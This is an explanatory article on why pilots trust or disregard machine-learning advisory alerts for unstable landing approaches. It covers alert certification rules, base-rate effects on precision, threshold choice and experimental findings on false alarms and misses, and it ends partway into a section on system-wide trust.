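# Pilot trust in AI advisory alerts and why warnings are disregarded

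## Advisory alerts, trust and reliance

An advisory alert is a cockpit message that tells pilots about a present or predicted condition and leaves them to decide how to respond. Airliners have long had alerts for existing problems, such as an engine fire or an open door. Machine learning has widened the range of things that engineers can try to predict. For example, a model trained on recorded flights can estimate, some miles from the runway, whether a landing approach will go badly. The model does not control the aircraft, so it helps only if a pilot notices the message, believes it and acts on it, and pilots do not always do so.

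An airliner is four nautical miles from touchdown when the amber word STABILIZE appears on the primary flight display, which shows speed, attitude and height. *Human-machine collaboration in destabilised approaches* (Beller, Bjurling and colleagues, 2025) describes a research simulator in Munich with such a message. It means that a model predicts an unstable approach, one outside set limits of speed, path, sink rate or configuration at a set height. In the paper's trial that height, called the stabilisation gate, was 1,000 feet above the airfield. A crew whose approach is unstable there should go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away. On a normal three-degree descent, the airliner is about one mile from the gate, or roughly 25 seconds at 150 knots. Its speed is a little high, but air traffic control asked for that, and the pilots have to decide whether to believe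 the message.

Beller and colleagues cite a Flight Safety Foundation task force that examined 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997 and found that unstabilised approaches were a causal factor in 66% of them.

### Alert levels

Certification rules already govern how cockpit alerts may interrupt the crew. The US rule is the Federal Aviation Administration's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), which took effect in January 2011. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a nearly identical rule, also numbered 25.1322, which comes directly after EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*.

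Both rules sort alerts by urgency. A warning is red and signals a condition that requires the crew's immediate awareness and immediate response. A caution, in amber or yellow, also requires immediate awareness, but the response can come later. An advisory requires awareness and may require a later response; it can be any colour except red or green. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. According to *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the FAA's guidance on the American rule, a line of text is normally enough for an advisory, in a place that the crew scans from time to time.

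The formal level called "advisory" is therefore narrower than the everyday idea of an advisory alert. STABILIZE is advisory in the everyday sense because the pilots decide what to do, but when shown in yellow it is formally a caution, and Beller and colleagues label it as one. A designer who chooses yellow must meet the requirements for a caution, which include a sound or vibration as well as the text, in one of the busiest minutes of the flight. A message at the formal advisory level would intrude less, but a crew with 25 seconds to spare might not see it in time.

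Two older systems give more urgent alerts. TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. When a collision threatens, it issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. TAWS, the terrain awareness and warning system that succeeded the ground proximity warning system (GPWS), compares the aircraft's position and path with the terrain and warns the crew before they fly into it. Despite the word "advisory", an RA is a time-critical warning under the FAA guidance, as is a terrain warning. Under that guidance, voice messages for such warnings should bring about an immediate, instinctive correction. This leaves pilots far less opportunity to question whether the system is right than they have with a prediction about the next mile of an approach.

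### False alerts and nuisance alerts

US and European rules require designers to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts but set no numerical limit on either. The guidance defines a false alert as an incorrect or spurious one caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensors. A nuisance alert comes from a system that is working as designed, but it is inappropriate or unnecessary in the situation. For example, a terrain warning set off by a broken sensor over flat country is false, while one that sounds as the crew deliberately flies a visual approach past a hill they can plainly see is a nuisance.

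This distinction works better for hardware than for statistical models. A model that wrongly predicts an unstable approach has not malfunctioned, because its designers knew beforehand that some share of its alerts would be wrong. Strictly read, the guidance makes such an alert a nuisance, and Beller and colleagues use that word for the one wrong alert in their trial. For predictions, it is clearer to classify alerts by outcome. An alert is false if the condition it reports does not exist or does not come about, and a nuisance if the system works as designed but the crew does not need the message.

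Judging an alert by the outcome can also be misleading. If the crew sees STABILIZE, extends the flaps, slows down and crosses the gate within limits, the alert looks false in the flight record, even though it worked as its designers intended.

The FAA warns that frequent false or nuisance alerts add to the crew's workload and lower their confidence in the alerting system, so pilots may ignore a real alert. Under its guidance, if a failure of the alerting function triggers an alert that interferes with flying, the crew must have a way to silence it, but not one they could operate by habit or reflex. The FAA also rules out pulling circuit breakers as the primary way to suppress a false alert, presumably because crews had been known to do it.

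### Fixed thresholds and learned predictions

Many cockpit alerts compare a measured value with a fixed limit. In the Munich trial, the criteria for a stable approach included a speed no more than 10 knots above or 5 knots below the reference landing speed, a sink rate of at most 1,000 feet per minute, and flaps and landing gear in the landing position. A pilot can check an alert tied to limits like these, for example by looking at the speed and seeing that it is 14 knots too high.

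The STABILIZE message, by contrast, comes from a classifier, a program trained to tell stable from unstable approaches using flight data monitoring records, which airlines routinely collect and analyse. The records came from Airbus A320-family aircraft. The classifier's inputs include speed, height, energy, wind, flap position and the variation in pitch and roll. It uses these to calculate a probability, which the software compares with a cut-off to determine whether the message appears. The designers' choice of cut-off determines how many alerts pilots see and how many of those are wrong.

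Every instrument may still show an acceptable value when the message appears, so a pilot cannot confirm it with a glance. Seeing which inputs drove the prediction might not help either, because a pilot can act on some of them, such as airspeed, but not on others, such as the date. Beller and colleagues print a sample output listing the five inputs that weighed most in one prediction. The altimeter pressure setting came first, the airspeed at four miles second, and the date fifth.

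### The four outcomes

Five pilots flew 24 approaches in the trial. The model assessed all of them, including those for which the researchers had switched off its display. Each approach falls into one of four categories, based on what the model predicted and how the approach turned out.

| | Approach was unstable | Approach was stable |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | True alert: 1 | False alert: 1 |
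| **No alert** | Miss: 7 | Correct silence: 15 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are true, here one in two. Recall is the share of events for which the system gives an alert, here one in eight. The base rate is the share of flights in which the event occurs, here 8 out of 24.

Two alerts are too few to judge a model by, and the base rate was high because the researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult. In an earlier test on recorded airline flights, the same model had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.53, which means that 17 in 20 alerts were correct but the model missed nearly half of the unstable approaches. Precision also depends on the base rate, so if an airline has fewer unstable approaches, a larger share of the same model's alerts will be false.

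### Trust, reliance and compliance

In their 2004 review *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust is the expectation that a system will help someone reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they have something to lose. A pilot relies on a system by letting its alerts, or the absence of alerts, guide what he or she does.

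Pilots' trust in an alerting system can easily differ from their reliance on it, so high trust scores on a questionnaire do not show that pilots will respond to its alerts. A pilot may doubt a resolution advisory but follow it because procedure requires it. Pilots who think highly of the approach assistant may still disregard a message that arrives too late to be useful.

Reliance has two parts. Compliance means doing what an alert calls for when it sounds, and reliance on silence means not checking for oneself when no alert sounds. Many experimenters call the second just "reliance", including Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), who measured the two separately in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*.

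Reliance on silence is the harder of the two to see, and the approach model shows why it matters. In the test on recorded flights, 97% of its "stable" predictions were correct. A pilot who stopped checking the speed whenever the display stayed blank would be right nearly every time, because most approaches are stable anyway, but the display would also stay blank for almost half of the unstable ones.

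Psychologists use the term "complacency" for monitoring an automated system too little. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, review studies that found it more often with highly reliable systems, particularly when people had other tasks to attend to. They treat complacency as related to trust but distinct from it, because a heavy workload can draw attention away even from a system the operator trusts little. Pilots have this kind of workload during approach and landing.

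### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

The standard vocabulary for getting reliance wrong comes from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's 1997 article on the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation, which both regulators list among the related documents in their alerting guidance. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to engage automation or leave it off. Misuse is relying on it too much. Disuse is neglecting it, or switching it off, when it would have helped. (Abuse is the designer's fault: automating a task without regard for the people who have to work with the result.)

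The same kind of person can rely on an alert too much (misuse) or too little (disuse). Wiczorek and Meyer found both tendencies in one student population. Eighty students in Tel Aviv sorted faulty products from sound ones by judging the length of bars on a screen, first alone and then with a red or green cue. The cue was right 90% of the time for half of them and 70% of the time for the others. The researchers set the difficulty so that an unaided person would do better than the worse system but not as well as the better one. They reasoned that students with the better system should rely on it and students with the worse one should rely on their own judgment. The first group relied on the cue too little and the second too much. Telling participants after each decision whether they had been right reduced the disuse but not the misuse.

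The students were also about as confident in their own unaided work as in the 90% system, although they were clearly worse at the task than the system. Those who trusted the system more did rely on it more. It is uncertain how far this applies to pilots, because half of the products were faulty, whereas the events that cockpit alerts report are usually rare, and a wrong answer only lost a student ten points in a lottery. Following the weaker cue now and then may not have been a mistake, since even a 70% cue has some value to a person who is unsure.

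Calibrated trust, the term that Lee and See made standard, is trust that matches what the system can and cannot do. In a joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European and international pilots' associations (ECA and IFALPA) say they want pilots neither to overtrust nor to undertrust an AI system. They want the system to offer options with a stated level of confidence and leave the choice to the pilot. They also argue that trust should follow from transparency, certification and training, and they object to regulators fostering it "as a branding exercise". The paper states what the profession wants and gives no data on what produces calibrated trust, but the objection is sound, because more trust is an improvement only for pilots who had too little.

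The right level of trust in a given system also depends on whether it has issued an alert. The approach model's test results justify a good deal of trust in its alerts, but much less in the absence of an alert when an approach looks doubtful. A pilot who trusts both equally will misjudge one of them.

### Three questions a pilot asks

A pilot who sees STABILIZE at four miles has a few seconds to judge whether the alert is true, whether they already knew about the problem, and whether they can still act on it, rather than to compute the alert's precision.

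A pilot can check whether an alert is true only by looking for a reason on the instruments, and this search can distract the crew. One pilot in the Munich trial described the worst case as a needless STABILIZE alert at a busy moment, when the crew searches for the parameter at fault, finds none, and meanwhile lets a parameter drift out of limits.

A true alert can still be worthless if the crew already knows about the problem. Pilots in the trial mentioned controllers who ask them to hold 170 knots until four miles from the runway. A crew that has agreed to this knows that it is flying fast, and why. However, *Evaluation of an Approach Stabilization Advisory system*, a study in a Boeing 737 simulator, reports that participants perceived only half of the unstabilised approaches as critical. An alert might help in the other half. But pilots who do not see an approach as critical may still have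 noticed the excess speed and judged it harmless, and they may dismiss the alert too.

Lead time is the time or distance between an alert and the last moment at which action still helps, so it depends on the action. Four miles out, a crew has plenty of time to prepare a go-around but very little to lose 20 knots. One pilot whom Beller and colleagues interviewed said that a prediction at that point was really preparation for a go-around. Another wanted it at six miles, which would leave about 1,000 feet of descent in which to change something. The first pilot also thought a late message could be dangerous because it could prompt a crew to think they can still make it and keep adjusting an approach they should already have abandoned.

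## Calculating how much an alert can help

Before any pilot has flown with an alert, a designer can estimate how many unstable approaches it will prevent. The estimate requires the model's recall, assumptions about the crews, and the base rate of unstable approaches at the airline that will use the system. Leaving out the base rate, which is easy to do, can make a poor alert look effective.

### Why alerts for rare events are mostly false

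*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) describes a hypothetical air cargo scanner that examines 10,100 items, 100 of which contain explosives. It raises an alarm for 90 of those 100, and also for 5% of the 10,000 harmless items, or 500. Of the 590 alarms that staff deal with, 90 (15%) are true. Harmless items outnumber dangerous ones by a hundred to one, so even a 5% error rate on them produces far more false alarms than true ones.

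The 5% is the false-alert rate, meaning the share of non-events for which the system gives an alert. It is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false, which here is 85%. Bayes' rule connects the false-alert rate with precision:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alert rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the true alerts and the denominator is all alerts, each as a share of all cases. The same rule is simpler in odds. The starting odds depend on where people use the detector, and in this example the odds that an item contains explosives are 1 to 100 before an alarm. An alarm multiplies them by the detector's recall divided by its false-alert rate. This is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, so the odds become 18 to 100.

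*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applied this reasoning to cars. Engineers had already developed sensitive alarm systems with low false-alarm rates, but collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of the alarms would be true. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note that precision is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds, and that operators often respond to such warnings slowly or not at all.

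Cazares thinks this is why systems that do well in testing can disappoint their users. Developers look at recall and the false-alert rate, whereas operators experience precision, the share of alerts that are true. As a quick check, Matthews (2025) suggests that a positive result is probably wrong if the test's error rates are higher than the base rate. Suppose that 4% of an airline's approaches are unstable and a model detects 64% of them. Its false-alert rate must then be below 2.7% for even half of its alerts to be true.

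### Moving a predictor to an ordinary airline

Zhenming Wang developed one of the early predictors of unstable approaches and wrote a dissertation on them, *A Methodology for Nowcasting Unstable Approaches* (2016). The results appear in SafeTeam's *Human Factors Design Principles for a Stabilised Approach Digital Assistant* (2023), a report from the research project that later ran the Munich trial. Wang collected 28 days of surveillance tracks from one runway at Newark, covering just over 8,100 approaches, and used 5,000 of those approaches to train a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning measurements into a probability. Six miles from the runway, the model had a precision of 76% and a recall of 63.9%.

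However, 47.6% of the approaches in the data counted as unstable. SafeTeam contrasts this with the 3–5% that the Flight Safety Foundation reports, and questions the criteria. *Method And Apparatus For Probabilistic Alerting Of Aircraft Unstabilized Approaches*, a patent application by Sherry, Shortle and Wang (2017), suggests one reason for the high figure. It counts an approach as unstable if the speed changes by more than 10 knots between 1,000 feet and the runway. A crew that crosses the gate 15 knots fast and is still slowing down fails this test, although the Flight Safety Foundation's criteria allow up to 20 knots above the reference landing speed.

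The calculation below estimates how the model would perform at an airline where 4% of approaches are unstable, assuming that its recall and false-alert rate stay the same. The published figures imply a false-alert rate of about 18%. In every 10,000 Newark approaches, 4,760 were unstable and the model flagged 63.9% of them, or 3,042. If those were 76% of all alerts, the model also flagged about 960 of the 5,240 stable approaches.

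At the ordinary airline, 400 approaches in 10,000 are unstable, and the model flags 256 of them. It also flags 18% of the 9,600 stable ones, or about 1,760. Crews would therefore see the message on one approach in five, and it would be correct 256 times out of 2,016, a precision of about 13%.

The assumption could be wrong in either direction. If the labels were too strict and only 4% of the Newark approaches were unstable by an airline's standards, the unchanged model would do even worse, because it flagged 40% of all approaches and at most one alert in ten could be correct. But a model retrained with better labels might do much better. SafeTeam does not regard the Newark results as conclusive, partly because two publications on the model are inconsistent. The 76% is not a reliable forecast of what pilots would experience.

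### What extra lead time costs

The Newark model made predictions at three distances. The table's last two columns are calculated from the published figures, again with recall and the false-alert rate held fixed.

| Distance from runway | Precision at Newark | Recall | An alert multiplies the odds by | Precision at a 4% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 62.7% | 45.8% | 1.9 | 7% |
| 6 miles | 76.0% | 63.9% | 3.5 | 13% |
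| 3 miles | 86.7% | 76.2% | 7.2 | 23% |

Precision and recall both fall when the prediction is made earlier. Ten miles from the runway, the crew has usually not yet slowed to landing speed or extended the landing flaps, and the controller may still change the plan. SafeTeam also describes a study of 79,766 recorded airline approaches, 3.91% of them unstable, in which performance fell as the prediction time increased from 5 to 40 seconds ahead. Jones's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* describes the same trade-off for car collision warnings. An earlier alert gives the driver more time but is more likely to be unnecessary, sometimes because the hazard goes away by itself.

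The three-mile figures are the best in the table but the least useful, because the gate is also about three miles out and the alert would arrive just as the crew reached it.

An earlier alert prevents more unstable approaches only if the extra time lets crews correct enough additional ones to make up for the lower recall. If crews could still correct 70% of the approaches flagged at six miles, they would have to correct 98% of those flagged at ten miles to prevent the same number of unstable approaches, and they would also get more false alerts.

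### The SafeClouds model

The model in the Munich trial came from an earlier European project, SafeClouds. Martínez, Fernández and colleagues built it from a year of data on 64,461 approaches to 89 European airports (*Forecasting Unstable Approaches with Boosting Frameworks and LSTM Networks*, 2019). They found that approaches typically became unstable about three miles out, so they had the model make its prediction at four miles to give pilots around 30 seconds' warning.

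In its offline test on recorded flights, the model had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.53. At those rates, if 400 of an airline's 10,000 approaches were unstable, the model would give about 212 true alerts and 37 false ones, and it would miss 188 unstable approaches. This assumes the same precision as in the test, but the test data probably contained more than 4% unstable approaches. Martínez and colleagues report that the model classified 96.85% of approaches correctly, which fits the other two figures only if about 5.6% were unstable. If the share of stable approaches that trigger an alert stayed the same instead, the airline would get 53 false alerts and a precision of 80%. If only 1% of its approaches were unstable, about half of the alerts would be false.

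By this calculation, an alert from the SafeClouds model multiplies the odds by nearly 100, compared with 3.5 for the Newark model at six miles. Part of the difference is probably due to the data, since flight recorders store details such as flap position and aircraft mass that surveillance tracks lack. The SafeClouds prediction also comes two miles later.

The accuracy of 96.85% is only slightly better than the 94.4% or so that a display would achieve by never showing an alert. Sherry and colleagues caution in their patent application that when few approaches are unstable, a model can predict the unstable ones very badly and still be accurate overall.

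The sources also disagree about what the 85% measures. Martínez and colleagues describe it as the share of unstable approaches that the model detected, which is recall, but SafeTeam and Beller and colleagues give it as precision. Precision is more likely to be right, because a model with 85% recall at this base rate would have been correct in about 99% of its "stable" predictions, and the reported figure is 97%. A designer who took 85% for the recall would overestimate the benefit of the alert by 60%.

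Martínez and colleagues also trained a neural network that updates its prediction every second. SafeTeam lists its recall as 0.98 and its precision as 0.77. The test counted individual seconds of flight rather than whole approaches, so these results are not directly comparable with the first model's, though they look far better. The published figures imply that about 17% of those seconds were unstable. If only 4% were, precision would be about 40%. An airline still couldn't tell from that figure how many stable approaches would include a false alert, because the network makes many predictions during each approach.

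All these figures come from test flights in the same data set as the training flights, so performance at another airline may be worse. Beller and colleagues used their simulator's flight model to re-fly 88 unstable approaches from an airline outside the training data, and the SafeClouds model flagged only 21. They could not tell whether the airline, the airports or the simulated aircraft caused the low detection rate.

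### Setting the threshold

A lower cut-off means fewer misses but more false alerts, so the choice depends on what each error costs. Suppose the model gives a probability *p* that an approach will be unstable. If the message appears, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that it is false, at a cost *F*. If it does not appear, there is a chance *p* of a miss, at a cost *M*. The alert is worth giving when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as:

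*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is as bad as a false alert, the cut-off is 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad (an assumed figure), the cut-off is 5%.

This rule sets the cut-off too low because it is correct only if every true alert prevents all the harm of a miss. If only a share *e* of true alerts changes the outcome, the cut-off becomes *F* ÷ (*F* + *e* × *M*). For *e* = 0.14, the value in the worked example below, the cut-off rises from 5% to 27%. A system that pilots often disregard should therefore give fewer alerts.

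*F* and *M* are hard to quantify. A miss does not always lead to an accident, because the crew may notice the problem without help and go around at the gate. In the study of 79,766 approaches, however, crews did not go around on 97% of the unstable ones. A false alert takes at least some of the crew's attention and at worst causes a needless go-around, which burns extra fuel, causes delay and adds work for the controllers. Crews in the same study went around on about 27 approaches in 10,000. If crews went around on 40% of false alerts, the Newark model at six miles would cause about 700 needless go-arounds in 10,000 approaches and the SafeClouds model about 15.

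False alerts can also make pilots less willing to act on the next alert. The share *e* therefore depends on the threshold, and a designer who treats *e* as fixed will set the threshold too low. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, who showed that a person with an automated aid may do better than a person alone, but only when the aid's false-alarm rate is relatively low.

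The SafeClouds developers do not state a cost ratio, and their aim is unclear. Martínez and colleagues write that they want to minimise false negatives (misses), but they explain this as avoiding predictions of instability for flights that could have landed normally, which are false alerts. Their model gives few false alerts but has many misses, so it fits the explanation better than the stated aim.

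Beller and colleagues moved the cut-off to get more alerts in the simulator. Their software treated any model output below 0.95 as a prediction of an unstable approach. This wording suggests that the output is the probability of a stable approach, in which case the alert appeared whenever the predicted risk of an unstable approach was above 5%. The real risk may have been lower. SafeTeam explains that the SafeClouds developers added synthetic unstable approaches to the training data because real ones were scarce. Doing so tends to inflate the predicted risk, so engineers have to check the model's probabilities against real frequencies before they apply a cut-off based on costs.

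A second check can raise precision without a stricter first threshold. In the cargo example, Cazares sends the 590 flagged items to a better and more expensive scanner, which confirms 88 of the 90 real threats and wrongly flags 20 of the 500 harmless items. Precision rises from 15% to 81%, while overall recall falls only from 90% to 88%. Similarly, a cockpit system could withhold a prediction made at six miles until another at four miles confirms it. At 150 knots, this would shorten the lead time by about 50 seconds. The second prediction would help much less if it relied on the same data as the first and made the same mistakes.

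### Events averted

The number of unstable approaches that an alert prevents is:

events averted = real events × recall × share new to the pilot × share heeded × share still correctable

The table shows this calculation for 10,000 approaches. Only the recall comes from a test. The base rate and the three shares below the recall are assumed for illustration.

| Step | Value | Approaches remaining |
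|---|---|---|
| Unstable approaches | 4% (assumed) | 400 |
| The model gives an alert | 0.53 (offline test) | 212 |
| The pilot did not already know | 0.5 (assumed) | 106 |
| The pilot heeds the alert | 0.4 (assumed) | 42 |
| There is still time to correct the approach | 0.7 (assumed) | 30 |

On these assumptions, the alert prevents about 30 of the 400 unstable approaches. If pilots heeded every alert, it would prevent 74. If the model detected all 400 but pilots still heeded only 40% of the alerts that were news to them, it would prevent 56. In this example, the developers would gain more by getting pilots to act on the existing alerts than by eliminating every miss.

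Each share applies only to the approaches left after the previous step. An airline that wants to replace the assumed 0.4 with a measurement should therefore count only alerts given to pilots who didn't already know they were fast. Pilots who did know may have been about to slow down anyway, so counting them would make the alert look more persuasive than it is.

The last share depends on what the alert is for. Beller and colleagues call an unstable approach preventable if timely action by the pilot could still keep it within limits after the gate. They also want the assistant to prompt a go-around when it is too late to do so. A go-around is almost always possible at four miles, so for go-around prompts the last share is close to 1, and the same assumptions give about 42 approaches. These would count as avoided landings, and the airline would have to accept the extra go-arounds.

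A drop from 400 to 370 would also be hard to detect in an airline's records. Chance alone would move a count of 400 up or down by about 20 from one set of 10,000 approaches to the next, so a single before-and-after comparison could easily miss a real effect of this size or show one that did not exist.

The formula leaves out false alerts, but they affect the result by changing the share of alerts that pilots heed. With the same assumed shares, the Newark model at six miles would avert about 36 events, slightly more than the SafeClouds model, because its recall is higher. It would issue 2,016 alerts, or 56 for each event averted, compared with about 8 for the SafeClouds model. Pilots are unlikely to heed 40% of new alerts from a system that is wrong seven times out of eight. If they heeded only 10%, the Newark model would avert 9 events.

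## What experiments show about false alarms and missed events

The 40% of new alerts that pilots heed in the worked example is an assumed figure. Psychologists have measured what raises or lowers that share, mostly with students doing computer tasks and occasionally with pilots in simulators. False alerts usually make people respond later or less often, but the effect is much weaker in some groups of professionals than in students.

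### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

The name "cry-wolf effect" goes back to a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment that measured the effect in 138 undergraduates. The students worked on a demanding hand-eye task while cockpit alarms sounded, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% answered either all of the alarms or none.

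Matching, or answering alarms only as often as they are true, is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally serious. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), because the alarms they skip are as likely to be true as the rest. If ignoring a true alarm is more serious than answering a false one, matching does even worse.

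If pilots behaved like these students, the share of alerts they heed would equal the precision. They would heed 85% of the SafeClouds model's alerts and 13% of the Newark model's alerts at six miles, instead of the 40% assumed in the worked example. The SafeClouds model would then avert about 63 unstable approaches in 10,000 and the Newark model about 11, even though the Newark model detects more of them. But both precisions lie outside the range that Bliss and colleagues tested, and results from undergraduates at a computer are weak evidence of how a crew on approach would behave.

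Pilots' response rates also vary with how they are asked to respond. In *Alarm Reaction Patterns by Pilots as a Function of Reaction Modality* (Bliss, 1997), 24 pilots from Alabama faced alarms that were true 75% of the time. They reacted faster when pressing a key but answered more alarms when responding by voice, though both responses demand far less of a crew than a go-around does.

### Do false alerts and misses do different harm?

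Joachim Meyer, who distinguished compliance with alerts from reliance on silence in articles published in 2001 and 2004, linked each to a different kind of error. False alerts should lower compliance because they make an alarm less believable. Misses should reduce people's trust in silence and send them back to their instruments, at the expense of their other tasks. An ideal operator would keep the two responses separate, and would completely trust the silence of a system that gives many false alerts but never misses anything.

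*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students at the University of Illinois used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge. On half of the 30-second trials the gauge left its permitted range, and because that range changed every time, noticing the failure took some mental arithmetic. Eight students worked without help, and three other groups of eight each used a different automated aid that gave spoken alerts. One aid was perfect, one was prone to false alerts and one was prone to misses. Each imperfect aid was right on 60% of trials, and the experimenters told the students beforehand which error to expect.

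The percentages in the table follow from how many correct and incorrect alerts the experimenters programmed. Sensitivity measures how well the students distinguished real failures from normal readings, with whatever help they had. A sensitivity of zero would mean they did no better than guessing.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Prone to false alerts | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
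| Recall | – | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Silences that were correct | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Time to report a failure after a true alert | 0.91 s (no alert) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Sensitivity | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

False alerts clearly lowered compliance. After a true alert, students with an aid prone to false alerts took four times as long to respond as those with the perfect aid, and longer than students with no aid. They still accepted 93% of the true alerts, so the delay probably came from checking the gauge each time. Misses did not lower compliance, and students responded to the miss-prone aid's rare alerts as quickly as to the perfect aid's.

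The gauge always gave the students a definite answer, which a pilot who sees STABILIZE may not get from the instruments.

Dixon and colleagues used the joystick task to measure how much students relied on the aid's silence, since a student who trusted it could ignore the gauge and track the target well. In the seconds before any alert or failure, the average tracking error was 243 with the false-alert-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone one, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or none. False alerts therefore drew students' attention to the gauge even while the aid was silent, although its silence was never wrong. The difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that false alerts harm a second task more than misses do.

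Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alerts may lower people's trust in the aid as a whole because people notice them more readily than misses. They also suggest that the large number of alerts may be disruptive, or that the students may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alert, although they point out that these students decided more slowly than the other groups. Looking early would have been sensible, because this aid gave an alert on 72 of the 80 trials. The SafeClouds model would give one on about one approach in 40, so its crews would have no such reason to keep checking.

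Earlier drone simulations gave weaker evidence for the same pattern. In one by Dixon and Wickens, pilots and students flew a mission while an aid monitored four gauges. More misses affected only how much participants relied on the aid's silence, while more false alerts seemed to affect both that and how they responded to alerts. However, participants met only two or three errors of a given kind. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, also recorded where people looked and found that frequent false alerts drew their eyes to the gauges and away from their other work. In four experiments with a cockpit traffic display, Colcombe found that people did worse on a second task when the alerts had a higher false-alarm rate.

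Other experimenters have also found that misses slightly lower compliance. Designers can use Meyer's distinction to identify the two behaviours to measure, but it does not imply that each kind of error will affect only one of them.

### The 70% figure

According to a widely quoted rule, an aid that is less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. The rule comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, in which reliability means the share of all cases, with or without an alert, that the aid judges correctly. From 16 studies, they pooled 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. A comparison scored 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if neither effect was clear. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from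 63% to 77%.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, redid the analysis for the FAA. They dropped seven of the studies, most of which lacked a usable comparison with unaided people, and added three. They replaced the scores with effect sizes, which express the difference an aid makes in standard deviations of performance. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, and a negative value means people did worse with the aid. The new line crossed zero at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

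The table shows some of their data. Where a row has two values or a range, the experimenters measured performance in more than one way or tested more than one version of the aid.

| Task | Participants | Reliability | Precision | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge and joystick, aid prone to false alerts | Students | 60% | 56% | −2.37, −2.23 |
| Gauge and joystick, aid prone to misses | Students | 60% | 100% | −1.01, 0.37 |
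| Drone mission | Pilots and students | 64% | 67% or 94% | −0.78 to −0.42 |
| Drone mission | Pilots and students | 80% | 89% | −0.33, −0.02 |
| Helicopter flight | Pilots | 70% | 100% | 0.00, 0.97 |
| Driving | Experienced drivers | 71% | 56% | 1.07 |
| Air traffic control | Certified controllers | 75% | 75% | 0.49 |
| Visual search | Students | 75% | 23% | 1.02, 1.84 |
| Baggage screening | Volunteers, not screeners | 78% | 47% | 0.61 to 2.46 |

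Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in effect size. In another visual search experiment, an aid with 67% reliability produced effects of about 3, among the largest in the data. Every negative effect came from two studies by one research group, the drone simulation by Dixon and Wickens and the journal version of the joystick experiment, and without them there would be no crossing point.

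Precision did not predict the benefit either. The visual search aid helped a great deal despite a precision of 23%, perhaps because it showed people where to look and they could dismiss a wrong cue quickly. A system with many false alerts may also help pilots, but only if they can check each alert as easily.

The 70% figure can mislead when events are rare because, like any overall accuracy score, it includes the cases where a system correctly gives no alert. At an airline where 4% of approaches are unstable, the Newark model at six miles would be right about 81% of the time, comfortably above 70%, even though most of its alerts would be false.

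Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty assessing a conflict probe, software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are likely to pass too close to each other. The probe's reliability was above the whole confidence interval when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs for which it correctly gave no warning, and below it when they counted none of those pairs.

Whether an aid helps also depends on how well people do without it. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked 70 people at Dalhousie University to find mines in sonar images. The aid classified about 83% of the images correctly. After some practice, the participants classified about 84% correctly on their own and 81% or 82% with the aid.

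Even an aid that is better than its user may help only a little. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people worked with a fairly sensitive aid that also estimated its own certainty. They used its judgments much less efficiently than people working in pairs use each other's.

The 70% figure is an average over a few laboratory tasks. To set a minimum standard for a cockpit alert, a designer has to compare crews with and without it, at a realistic base rate.

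### Distrust that spreads between instruments

False alerts from a new assistant might damage pilots' trust in the cockpit alerts they already use. Stephen Rice and others use the term "system-wide trust" for the idea that people judge a set of aids as one system instead of judging each on its record.

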